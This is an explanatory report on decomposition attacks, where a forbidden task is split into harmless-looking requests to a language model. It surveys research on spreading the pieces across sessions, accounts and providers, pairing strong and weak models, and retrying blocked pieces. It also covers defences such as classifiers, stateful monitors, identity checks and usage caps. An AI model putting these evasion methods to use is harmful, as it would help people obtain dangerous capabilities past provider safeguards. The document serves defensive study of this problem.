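# Usage caps and account-level controls against harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests

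## Split tasks, accounts and the controls a provider has

Large language models answer questions, write text and code, and use software tools to carry out long tasks. Most people use the strongest models through a provider, the company that runs the model, either in a chat application or through a programming interface that other businesses build into their products. Providers forbid certain uses, such as help with making weapons or breaking into computer systems. They train their models to refuse these requests and run filters to catch requests the models fail to refuse.

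In a decomposition attack, a person splits a forbidden task into requests that each look permissible and combines the answers outside the service. The model's refusals and the provider's filters may work as designed, and the person still gets the forbidden help. Stopping this requires controls that cover more than a single request. Providers have such controls: caps on an account's usage, records of its past requests, checks on its owner's identity, suspensions and bans. The main difficulty is that nearly all of them depend on the provider knowing which requests belong together.

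### The path of a request

A request reaches the provider from an account, the registration under which the provider admits and bills a customer. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI treats account details, usage statistics and billing information as a separate category from the text that customers send. A provider can run two of the simplest controls with this kind of data alone, without reading what customers write. A rate limit caps the number of requests or tokens (the word fragments that models process and generate) an account may use in a short period. A quota caps the account's total use over a longer period, such as a day or a month.

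One account may belong to one person or to a company whose product, such as a tutoring service, serves thousands. In the second case, the provider sees every user's requests under the same account and cannot tell the users apart without the company's help. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that businesses attach a safety identifier to their requests. This is a stable label for each end user, which the business makes by scrambling a username or email address so that OpenAI does not receive the original. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also lets business customers choose whether to pass on such labels.

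The request also belongs to a session, which is one conversation or one run of an agent (a model working through a task in many steps, usually with tools). When the model answers, it can see the session's earlier messages. A new session starts without them, though the provider may still store them.

An answer usually has to pass a per-request classifier before it reaches the customer. This filter allows or blocks each request based on that request and, at most, the conversation it belongs to. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes one example. For every exchange, a probe that takes little compute reads the model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while processing the exchange. If the probe flags an exchange, a more powerful classifier reads the question and answer together and makes the final judgement. In a month of traffic to one model,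 Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation, which is little enough for a provider to screen every exchange.

An account's history can also affect whether a model answers a request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. Under this setting, GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests, so it may refuse a question on one account that it would answer on another.

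By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include the prompt, the response and the classifier's output. In June 2026, Anthropic extended 30-day retention to business customers of its most capable models whose text had previously been deleted. Its reason, given in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, was that "some attacks only become visible across multiple requests". Some customers still have agreements under which the provider keeps no text. OpenAI's existing safety systems evaluate each of these customers' interactions individually, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

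Logging requests doesn't prevent misuse unless something checks the logs. A stateful monitor keeps a record of earlier requests and uses it to judge new ones. Some monitors do little more than count. In the procedure that OpenAI's *Safety checks* sets out, a classifier sorts requests by risk, and a customer organisation that repeatedly reaches high levels gets errors and a warning, then loses access to the model if it continues. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes another kind of monitor, which summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together to find behaviour that breaks the rules only in aggregate.

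### A task in five harmless pieces

Suppose a father is building a puppet theatre as a birthday surprise for his daughter. He asks a model five questions, each on a different day and in a new session: how to hang a small curtain that parts in the middle, how to build a wooden frame that folds flat, how to light a narrow space from above without dazzling people in front of it, how to fix buttons to felt so that a child cannot pull them off, and how long a six-year-old will sit still. Nobody could tell from any one question that he is building a puppet theatre. Someone who saw all five would probably guess it, though a school play would fit nearly as well.

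Suppose the provider had a rule against puppet theatres. It would refuse a direct question about building one, but it would answer each of the father's five questions, correctly under the rule, and he would put the pieces together in his garage, where the provider can't see. Tightening the filter would not help much, because other people want the same pieces. If the filter blocked the father's question about the curtain, it would also block someone refitting a caravan who asks it in the same words and needs the answer just as much. The caravan owner's question is a matched benign request, meaning an ordinary user's request for the same thing that an attacker needs as one piece of a task.

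Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave the method an early formal description and named it mosaic prompting. They wrote the forbidden whole as

w = S({e₁, e₂, …, eₙ}),

where each e is a piece that the rules permit and S is the structure, the knowledge of how the pieces fit together. The attacker can obtain each piece in a separate context, so a filter that checks one piece has neither the other pieces nor S. That holds however clever the filter is. In a footnote they credit Isaac Asimov with a very similar idea: in his fiction, several robots that may not harm humans each perform an act that looks innocent to them, and together they poison someone.

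Glukhov and colleagues also describe where the method fails. The attacker has to know S and which pieces to ask for. Any text can be split into letters, which every model will supply, but a person who could put them in the right order would already have the text. A dangerous split lies somewhere between such trivial pieces and the forbidden request itself, and Glukhov and colleagues thought the practical risk had to be judged case by case. They concluded that providers should stop expecting a better filter to solve the problem and treat it as a matter of computer security, where access controls and user monitoring are standard tools.

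A year later, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) automated the procedure in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* and called it a decomposition attack. The attacker controls a second model that writes the subquestions, extracts what is useful from the replies and assembles the final answer. This loosens the earlier limit somewhat, since the attacker no longer has to work out all of S alone.

The same paper distinguishes decomposition from jailbreaking. A jailbreak makes a model give a forbidden answer outright, so a person, or in principle a filter, can check whether it worked by looking at the output. A decomposition attack may produce no forbidden output, and its success shows only in what the attacker can now work out or do. A multi-turn attack spreads the objective over the messages of one conversation, so a monitor can read the whole history in one place. Some attacks on classifiers also break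 harmful text into pieces but have the model put them back together, which happens within an exchange that the classifier can examine.

Splitting a task is only worth worrying about if the attacker needed the provider in the first place. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, therefore admit a task to their study under three conditions. The protected model refuses it when asked directly. The attacker's own local model cannot complete it alone. And the local model can split it into two or more requests, each of which a filter ought to allow if it had nothing else to go on. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, turn the second condition into a measure, misuse uplift, which is how much better an attacker does with the protected model than with the tools they already have:

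Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T).

Here T is a set of forbidden tasks, r_attack is the share of them that the attacker completes with the protected model's help, and r_weak is the share that a weaker model without safeguards completes alone. If the weak model completes 60 tasks in 100 and the attacker completes 65, the uplift is five percentage points, and even a perfect control on the protected model would reduce the attacker's success rate only slightly.

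### Three ways to spread the pieces

The father used one account and five sessions. This is the simplest way to spread a task, and it is enough to defeat a filter that reads one conversation at a time. *Magnet* (2026), a study of misuse across sessions, argues that current detection fails mainly because safeguards carry nothing over from one session to the next, and regards long conversations as the lesser problem. But all five questions came from the same account, so a stateful monitor for that account can link them. Brown and colleagues tested their defence in this setting, and assumed that the provider can trace every query to a single user with a stable identifier.

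Spreading a task over many accounts weakens account-level controls. Each account has a short, unremarkable history and its own rate limit and quota, so the total usage allowed grows with the number of accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack built for research, in which one model holds the full objective and gives narrow pieces of work to agents in separate contexts, which stand in for separate user accounts. A monitor that scores one context at a time can score only the narrow pieces. To catch the attack, a provider has to compare accounts. It can look for linkage, which is evidence that several accounts belong to one person or group, such as a shared payment method. It can also group accounts by the similarity of their requests, as the study's monitor does.

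Either way, the provider is inferring something it cannot observe. Sun and colleagues define a linkable group as a set of requests that appear to the provider to come from one user, and an access coalition as whoever can actually pool the answers. One coalition may be behind many groups that nothing visible connects, and one group, such as the tutoring service's account, may contain requests from many people who have never met.

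The third way is to use several providers, or a provider and a model that runs on the attacker's own machine. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) examined attackers who use a strong model only for benign work and a weak one to produce the forbidden result. Agents add further routes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes attacks whose parts go to different tools and outside agents, so none of them has the wider context. In these cases, even a perfect record of every account at one company would contain only some of the pieces, and no provider receives logs from a model on the attacker's machine.

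An attacker can combine all three, with several sessions on each of several accounts at more than one company.

### What each control watches

The controls differ first of all in the unit they watch, and this largely settles which kind of spreading gets past them.

| Unit | Control | What it works from | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Per-request classifier | One question and its answer | Pieces that are harmless alone |
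| Conversation | The same classifier, given the session's history | All messages in one session | A task spread over sessions |
| Account | Rate limits, quotas, stateful monitors, throttling, bans | Amounts used, stored text, earlier flags | A task spread over accounts |
| Group of accounts | Linkage, grouping of similar requests | Payment details, timing, content | Accounts with no visible connection; other providers |
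| Verified person | Know-your-customer checks | Who the customer is and sometimes why they want access | Several people working together; other providers |

Throttling means slowing or reducing an account's access without closing it. A know-your-customer (KYC) check, a term from banking, means verifying who a customer is, and sometimes why they want access, before serving them. It helps against split tasks by making new accounts harder to get, which makes the counts used by the controls in the rows above it more reliable. The provider learns nothing from it about any particular request.

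A provider should not simply monitor the largest unit it can, because a larger unit includes more unrelated users' requests along with the attacker's. If a monitor merges requests from a caravan owner, a market trader with a folding stall and a parent worried about buttons into one history, that history will look like one person's plan to build a puppet theatre, though nobody is building one. The provider also cannot give the monitor a complete list of harmful intentions to look for, because, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out, nobody can know them all in advance.

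Researchers score monitors on recall, the share of attacks a monitor catches, and on the false positive rate, the share of harmless use it wrongly flags. Because attacks are rare, the false positive rate has to be very low before a monitor is usable. On a service with ten million harmless sessions a day, a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag ten thousand of them.

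## Why checking each request alone misses split tasks

A classifier that checks each request alone gives the same score to an attacker's question and a benign request with the same wording. On such questions, its recall equals its false positive rate. If it blocks 30% of the attackers' requests, it also blocks 30% of the matching benign ones. A larger classifier with more training data may change that percentage, but the two rates will still be equal.

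### One question, two kinds of asker

A general question about the proteins on the surface of viruses could come from a student, a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) places such questions in a grey zone, where the harm depends on who is asking and why. Asking for a reason does not help much, because the filter receives only what the user writes, and an attacker can make up a reason.

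Anthropic ran into this with Claude Fable 5, which it launched with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these fallbacks then dropped by about 85% in testing. People asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework benefited most. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists cannot yet use Fable 5 for research. The retraining helped where harmless and dangerous requests differ in content, but in these remaining fields the two are often alike. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, for example, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

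### How much a permitted answer leaks

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues call someone who works out forbidden knowledge from permitted answers an inferential adversary. Such a person succeeds by degrees, and the paper measures the gain as a change in belief. Suppose the attacker wants the answer to a forbidden multiple-choice question. Let p_before and p_after be the probabilities that the attacker gives to the correct option before and after questioning the model. The impermissible information leakage is

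IIL = p_after × log(p_after / p_before).

The logarithm measures how many times more confident the attacker has become. The factor in front gives little weight to gains that leave the attacker nearly as ignorant as before. Increases in confidence from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the first counts as a leak of 1.98 and the second as 0.02.

Glukhov and colleagues tested this on biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions that stands in for hazardous knowledge. They kept only questions that a filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged as unsafe, and put the same filter in front of the target model. A smaller model served as the attacker. When that model was Mistral-7B, decomposition leaked an average of 0.95 per biology question, compared with 0.43 for PAIR, an automated jailbreak. An attacker who starts from a one-in-four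 guess gains about 0.93 by becoming 80% sure of an answer, and about 0.43 by becoming 55% sure. Decomposition also set off the filter less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15 for PAIR, in attacks of about six exchanges. In chemistry, decomposition again leaked more on average, but with Mistral-7B the difference was small enough to be chance.

To guarantee safety against such an attacker, a provider would have to cap the leakage itself. Let ε be the most that one answer may leak on average, whatever the question and whatever the attacker already believes. After k answers in separate sessions, the total leak is at most kε plus a term that measures how much the answers depend on one another. That term is zero if the answers are independent given what the attacker already believes. Because small leaks can add up over many questions, the provider has to choose ε based on the whole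 series.

Glukhov and colleagues construct one defence that meets such a cap. The model gives its normal answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise, where

t = min(ε / L, 1)

and L is the largest average leak that any single unprotected answer could cause. Ordinary users lose in the same proportion, since the expected usefulness of an answer falls to t times what it was. Suppose L is 0.5 and the provider wants ten answers together to leak no more than 0.5. Then ε is 0.05 and t is 0.1. The attacker gets nine empty replies in ten, and so does the caravan owner who wants to hang a curtain.

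Random blanks are a crude defence, but a second theorem limits how much better a cleverer one could do. Under any mechanism that keeps to the cap ε, an ordinary user can learn at most ε plus two further terms from an answer. The first term is large when the user wants to know something far from the forbidden subject, and the second is large when the answer would push an attacker towards harmless conclusions. Someone who wants help with a poem may therefore lose nothing, while a toxicologist whose question overlaps with the forbidden one can learn little more than ε.

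The theorems show that there is a loss and who suffers it, but not how large it is on a real service. Calculating its size requires L, which depends on the beliefs of every attacker the provider wants to guard against. The theorems also assume a defence that treats all askers alike and keeps no memory between sessions. In their terms, Anthropic has set t to zero for Fable 5's own answers on dual-use biology.

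### Giving the strong model only the harmless work

An attacker who also has a weak model without restrictions can use it for the parts that are forbidden but easy, so only the other parts need to look harmless. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* tested this on 300 programming tasks that called for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone succeeded on none of them. Llama 2 70B alone succeeded on 2%, or 3% when it split the tasks and did all the parts itself. Together the two models succeeded on 43%. Since splitting the tasks barely helped Llama alone, most of the increase must have come from Opus, which wrote only ordinary code.

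The result also depends on which weak model is used. Mistral 7B scored 24% alone and 50% with Opus, while Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25% to 31%. GPT-4 judged the code, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for judging errors to explain.

Attackers can also use harmless answers to train another model. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that fine-tuning an open model on such answers closed about 40% of the gap between it and an unrestricted frontier model on hazardous chemistry tasks.

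### Questions that models refuse and attackers need

WMDP has a weakness as a test of split tasks. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions when asked directly, and an attacker has no reason to split a question that the model will simply answer. So they built a harder set, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions into 4,800 more dangerous candidates, and three filters followed:

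- Several strong models that rarely refuse had to agree on the answer, as a stand-in for its being correct. This left 4,042 questions.
- A safety-trained model, Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, had to refuse the question. This left 1,227.
- Weaker models had to get it wrong in at least four runs out of five. This left 50 biology questions, with a smaller set on cybersecurity.

The last two filters leave only questions on which splitting a task could produce misuse uplift.

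Each attack could call the strong model twelve times per question. The figures are percentages of the biology questions answered correctly, counting refusals as wrong.

| Model attacked | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split task | Split task, improved method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
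| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

Splitting had the clearest advantage against GPT-5, which refused nearly everything and resisted jailbreaks best. An ordinary jailbreak worked better than splitting against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions anyway.

The rise from 1.3% to about 50% overstates what the attacker gained, because a refusal scores zero while guessing among four options gets about a quarter right. When the attacker's weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, did every step itself, it scored between 28% and 33%. GPT-5's help added between 12 and 23 percentage points to that baseline, which is still a substantial gain from a model that would answer almost none of the questions directly.

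Brown and colleagues also checked whether the gain came merely from spending more computation on each question. Splitting made the results worse on questions the strong model answered, but on questions it refused, accuracy rose with the number of pieces. Splitting helps the attacker because the pieces get past refusals, even though working in fragments lowers accuracy.

Individual pieces of a split task gave filters little evidence of an attack. The researchers scored filters by AUC, the probability that a filter rates a random attack prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on pieces of split tasks. After training on examples of the attacks it would face, it reached 0.89 on jailbreaks but only 0.76 on pieces. The harmless prompts in this test were pieces of ordinary WMDP questions on similar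 subjects, which makes the test hard but also makes it the relevant comparison for matched benign requests.

### Newer models and agents

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested newer models than the 2024 and 2025 ones in the BSD table, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and had them act as agents rather than answer questions. Its benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks in a simulated company with databases, file storage, code repositories and staff chat. The tasks include data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. The researchers built each task from a graph of steps, none of them harmful alone, and a language model turned the task into an average of six instructions. The researchers cleared the agent's conversation history before every instruction to imitate an attacker who uses a different account each time. Only the agent's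 changes to files and records carried over.

Six of the seven agents refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given them whole. When given the tasks in pieces, the same six refused at least one piece in only 6% to 17% of cases, and their rate of complete success rose from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused fewer of the whole tasks, and its complete success rate rose from 16% to 32%.

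Kothamasu and colleagues ran the pieces of the split tasks through three filters they had not used to build the tasks. The filters labelled about 97% of the pieces harmless, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed. Split tasks usually failed because the agent made a mistake with the software. Refusals accounted for 3% to 32% of failures, depending on the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but the researchers attributed this to overthinking, so the lower figures are not evidence of better safeguards.

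*Magnet* separates the effect of splitting a task from the effect of spreading the pieces over sessions, which neither benchmark does. An expert divided two objectives, a phishing kit and an incendiary weapon, into fixed lists of pieces. The researchers delivered each list in three ways: all in one prompt, one piece at a time in a single conversation, and one piece per new session. They tested each combination of objective and delivery method 20 times on each of nine models, for a total of 1,080 runs. On average, attacks succeeded in 18.7% of runs with one prompt, 26% with a single conversation and 37.4% with separate sessions, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

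Because the pieces stayed the same, the rise from 26% to 37.4% is a fair estimate of how much an attacker gains when each session starts without the others' history. The detector in the same paper tries to close this gap by keeping an inventory for each user. To do that, it must know which user each session belongs to, but Sun and colleagues model an attacker who can send any request from a fresh identity.

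The averages hide large differences between models. No form of splitting meaningfully raised attack success for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. As the pieces moved further apart, refusals caused a smaller share of the failed attacks, and agents losing necessary context caused a larger share. The bar for success was also fairly low. A run counted if it produced at least half the items on a checklist, so a phishing kit that counted as a success may have been too incomplete to deceive anyone.

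### Why better models may give more useful pieces

If the pieces are ordinary knowledge, a model that explains ordinary things better should also supply better pieces. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, turned this idea into a theorem. They start from an ideal model that has learned its training data perfectly and answers permitted questions accordingly. A real model falls short of it by Δ, the excess loss, averaged over the questions the attacker may ask. The attacker asks k questions in separate sessions and combines the answers by a fixed procedure. Let R be the probability that the combination is a forbidden result, and R* the same probability with the ideal model's answers. Then

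|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2).

The excess loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Because the sessions are independent, the divergences of the k answers add up. Pinsker's inequality uses this sum to limit how much the probability of any event can differ between the two models, and combining the answers by a fixed rule cannot increase that difference. With five questions and an excess loss of 0.001, the limit is 0.05. If the ideal model's answers would produce the forbidden result 30% of the time, the real model's would do so between 25% and 35% of the time.

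Several conditions limit what follows from this. The training data must already contain the scattered ingredients, since otherwise R* is close to zero and a better model's risk only gets closer to zero. Larger models must have lower excess loss on the permitted questions, which Liao and colleagues assume from the usual scaling laws. The inequality works in both directions, so it implies that risk settles near whatever level the data supports as Δ shrinks, not that risk rises with model size. Safety training also complicates this because it deliberately moves a model's answers away from the training data.

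The bound also weakens as answers get longer, because the excess loss is measured over the whole answer and accumulates with every token. A model with an excess loss of 0.01 per token has an excess loss of 3 on a 300-token answer. With five questions, the bound is then about 2.7, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The theorem describes a mechanism clearly, but the evidence for answers of realistic length has to come from experiments.

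Liao and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, they trained small models of different widths on text that contained the facts behind 100 everyday instructions but never the instructions themselves. Wider models gave the missing instructions a higher probability. In the second, one unrestricted model split each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral questions and later assembled the answers. The researchers changed only the model that answered the questions. Four language models judged which of two assembled results would help an attacker more. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, results built from the larger models' answers won more often. Size was a weaker predictor of the winner across families, partly because some models refused more of the questions.

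### Where splitting gains less

Models refuse some pieces of a split task, but the answers they do give can still help the attacker. In the second experiment, DeepSeek-Chat flatly refused 11% of the neutral questions, the most of the eight models, and its answers helped the attacker comparatively little. GPT-5.2 flatly refused only 2% and partially refused another 19%. Its results were still competitive with the other models', so the parts it did answer must often have been enough. On BSD, GPT-5 answered only 48% of the pieces and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%, yet both gave the attacker substantial help.

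These refusals suggest that some of the pieces in research data are less innocent than the theory requires. Similarly, in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, a rater reading whole transcripts found a concretely harmful action in all but 34 of the 582 split harmful tasks. A good filter may therefore catch some attacks like those researchers generate automatically, but a careful attacker would avoid pieces that look harmful.

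An attacker who can get the pieces elsewhere gains less from the provider. Brown and colleagues repeated the BSD test, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with stronger open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the biology questions alone, and splitting them with GPT-5's help gave no uplift. Qwen2.5-72B gained 10 points from GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 405B gained 37, but Llama had started at only 34% because it refused many of the questions itself. With Gemini 2.5 as the strong model, the gains ranged from 12 to 47 points. On BSD's cybersecurity questions, uplift was modest even for the weak Qwen2.5-7B, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them when asked directly.

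DecompBench leaves this possibility open. To check that attackers need outside help, it used an unrestricted version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. That model refused nothing and completed none of the 253 tasks. But GLM-5.3, one of the six agents that completed between 43% and 68% of the split tasks, is an open-weight model, so an attacker could run it privately and give it the same pieces.

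## Rate limits and quotas

A usage cap hinders an attacker only if the task needs more requests than the cap allows, and most of the split tasks in the research need very few. Caps apply regardless of what a request says, so careful wording cannot get past them, whereas a filter cannot tell the pieces of a split task from ordinary questions.

### The token bucket

Many online services enforce rate limits with an algorithm called the token bucket. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, part of the company's documentation for developers, names it as the method behind the limits on Claude's programming interface. The tokens in the name are permits to send a request, not the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The algorithm has three rules:

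1. Each account has a bucket that holds at most b permits and starts full.
2. New permits arrive at a steady rate r. If the bucket is already full, they are lost.
3. Every request uses up one permit. If the bucket is empty, the provider rejects the request with an error, and the sender has to wait for the next permit.

For each account, the provider only has to store how many permits were left after the last request and when that request arrived. It calculates the refill when the next request arrives.

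If an account's bucket holds at most b permits and gains r permits a second, the account can send at most b + rt requests in any t seconds, because it can use only the permits already in the bucket and those that arrive during that time. With a full bucket of 10 and one new permit a second, an account can send 10 requests at once and one a second after that, or at most 70 in the first minute. To limit the amount of text instead of the number of requests, the provider makes each request use one permit per word fragment.

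Each account has its own bucket, so A accounts can send A(b + rt) requests. Someone who needs N requests and divides them evenly among the accounts has to wait

t = (N/A − b) / r,

or not at all if N/A is no larger than b. A small task fits into the initial burst and passes without delay. For a larger one, doubling the number of accounts cuts the wait by at least half.

### What providers count

OpenAI's *Rate limits* and Google's equivalent page describe similar systems. All three companies apply several limits at once, and a customer who reaches any one of them gets an error.

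| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose use counts together | Organisation | Organisation, and each project within it | Project |
| Requests | Per minute | Per minute or day | Per minute and day |
| Word fragments | Input and output separately, per minute | Per minute or day | Input, per minute |
| Spending | Per month | Per month | Per ten minutes, for some accounts |
| Reasons given | Misuse, capacity, fair distribution | Abuse, fair access, server load | Abuse, fair use, performance |

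These limits are generous. The lowest of Anthropic's three standard tiers allows 4,000 requests and 100,000 output tokens a minute for its Fable 5 models. At that rate, one account could collect 5,000 answers of 500 tokens each, or 2.5 million tokens, in about 25 minutes. OpenAI allows 5,000 requests a minute to its strongest models once a customer has bought $5 of credit.

All three companies mention abuse, but they mostly describe fraud or overload. OpenAI gives the example of someone flooding the interface with requests to disrupt the service. It also rejects traffic that grows too quickly, even when the customer is within every other limit. Anthropic starts new organisations on lower limits to guard against fraud and abuse, and raises them automatically as the organisation builds a history. Google's highest tier requires $1,000 in payments and 30 days since the first payment. Rules like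 these delay high-volume use from a new account, but they do little to stop someone who needs only a dozen answers.

Because the limits apply to organisations or projects, a tutoring service with thousands of pupils has one large allowance, and one pupil can use far more than the others without coming near it. OpenAI advises such businesses to set their own daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user, with a hard cap or manual review for anyone who exceeds it. The business decides whether to cap individual users.

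The chat applications do set limits for individual subscribers. Most paid Claude plans have one allowance that resets every five hours and another that resets every week, and Anthropic adjusts them to manage capacity and give everyone fair access. When the company introduced the weekly limits in 2025, it told VentureBeat that some customers were sharing accounts or reselling access, and it told subscribers that others were running Claude around the clock. Android Authority reported that OpenAI brought back five-hour limits for one plan in August 2026 to manage its computing resources. Free ChatGPT users have unlimited everyday text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, so the father with the puppet theatre could ask all five of his questions there in one morning.

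Subscribers can often pay to go past a limit. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains how they can continue at standard prices after using up their allowance, and OpenAI sells some subscribers an instant reset. This makes sense if the limit is meant to ration computing power, since the customer has paid for the extra use, but it also lets someone misusing the model pay to continue.

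The industry does not seem to regard ordinary usage caps as a defence against its most serious misuse risks either. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, lists safeguards ranging from filtered training data to identity checks, but no such caps. The closest safeguard it lists is slowing down users the provider already suspects, which it marks as experimental.

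### Fifty requests a day

Suppose a provider set a quota of 50 requests a day for each account, which is much stricter than any of these limits. The table shows how soon an attacker could finish tasks of different sizes.

| Requests needed | 1 account | 10 accounts | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | First day | First day | First day |
| 500 | 10 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| 5,000 | 100 days | 10 days | 1 day |

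A 12-request task uses about a quarter of one day's quota, which would not look unusual. To stretch it over a month, the provider would have to limit every user to one request every two and a half days. The quota delays the 5,000-request task, but only while the attacker has few accounts.

Nearly all the split tasks in the research are of the smaller kind. Sun and colleagues built programming tasks that each needed two to six pieces. Their main set of 91 tasks had 365 pieces, about four per task. The agent tasks in DecompBench averaged six instructions. Brown and colleagues allowed each attack twelve calls to the strong model per question, and trained their improved attacker on examples with three, six or twelve parts. A cap of three or four requests would have made that attacker somewhat less accurate, but no provider could sell a service with such a cap.

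Estimates for a whole biological weapons project are much higher. Some proposals for controlling misuse assume that a small group without top experts would need hundreds of requests, possibly thousands, because the model would replace many hours of expert advice. These figures are compatible with the benchmarks, which measure single questions or short tasks. If a project raised 100 questions as hard as those in Brown and colleagues' set, and each took twelve calls, it would need 1,200 requests, which would take one account 24 days with a quota of 50 a day.

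The assumption that a harmful project needs hundreds or thousands of requests may not hold for long. It supposes that a group uses the model for advice on one obstacle after another. A model that could supply the project's hardest idea might provide most of the harmful help in fewer than 30 answers. The number of requests is also a poor measure of how much an agent helps, because one instruction can start hours of work. OpenAI says its allowance for agent work does not correspond to a fixed number of messages, and estimates that Plus subscribers can send between 5 and 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in five hours, depending partly on the task.

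### Harms that need volume

Caps are more useful against misuse that needs a large number of answers, such as copying a model by training another on its output. If the copy requires a million answers, a quota of 50 a day means collecting them would take 20,000 days with one account, or 200 days with 100 accounts. Even the generous published limits can matter. If output costs $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 500 tokens each would cost $5,000, ten times what Anthropic's lowest standard tier lets a customer spend each month ($500). At the same price, 5,000 answers would cost $25, well under that limit.

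A cap can also slow someone who keeps trying variations of a blocked request. If each attempt has an independent probability p of passing the filter, each piece of a task takes 1/p attempts on average. A task with six pieces then takes about 60 requests when the filter blocks 90% of attempts, and about 6,000 when it blocks 99.9%. At 50 requests a day, the first would take two days and the second four months, so a quota adds very little to a weak filter but a lot to a strong one. Quotas slow jailbreaks more than split tasks, because most pieces of a split task pass the filter on the first attempt.

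Sun and colleagues tested two monitors in a setting arranged to favour the defence. Attack success was about 9% and 0% when attackers could try each piece only once, but rose to about 99% against both monitors when attackers could retry a blocked piece once. A cap would have to prevent even that single retry, and a cap on one account cannot do so if the attacker retries from another. Sun and colleagues name rate limits, along with payment and reliable linkage, among the measures that might help, but they do not test them. Their retry limits are the closest that either their experiments or those of Brown and colleagues come to measuring caps, but these limits restrict attempts at one piece instead of an account's total use.

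Long agent campaigns are a third case. An agent that works through many targets uses computing power for as long as it runs, so a limit on tokens or spending restricts it even when it receives few instructions. How much this helps depends on the harm. A criminal who uses agents to break into one company after another has fewer victims and earns less if each break-in takes twice as long. But a group trying to make a biological weapon needs to succeed only once. A 100-day delay helps if the provider or the police use the time to find the group, which a cap alone doesn't do.

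### Smaller allowances for sensitive subjects

A provider could set tighter caps only on more dangerous subjects. Each request would use up part of a daily allowance, and requests on more sensitive subjects would use more. With an allowance of 50 units, a cooking question might use one unit and a virology question ten, so a user could ask 50 questions a day about cooking or five about virology. A student with one question about viruses would still get a full answer, which a filter that blocks the whole field would prevent.

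Providers already have most of what they would need to weight usage caps by risk. OpenAI counts the same task more heavily against an allowance on some models and settings than on others, and Anthropic gives subscribers to some plans a separate weekly limit for Fable, its most capable generally available model. These weights depend on the model and the work it does, and OpenAI does not list topic as a factor. OpenAI's safety checks are closer to a risk-weighted cap because they count each organisation's high-risk requests.

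To set the weight, the provider only has to recognise the subject of a request, which is easier than recognising the intention behind it. Sun and colleagues tested how well eight scoring methods could distinguish requests for the programming functions used in their attacks from unrelated traffic, and five had an AUC of about 0.97 or higher. However, the provider has to know in advance which subjects to watch, and an attacker's pieces may fall outside them, since nobody would give extra weight to questions about buttons or small curtains.

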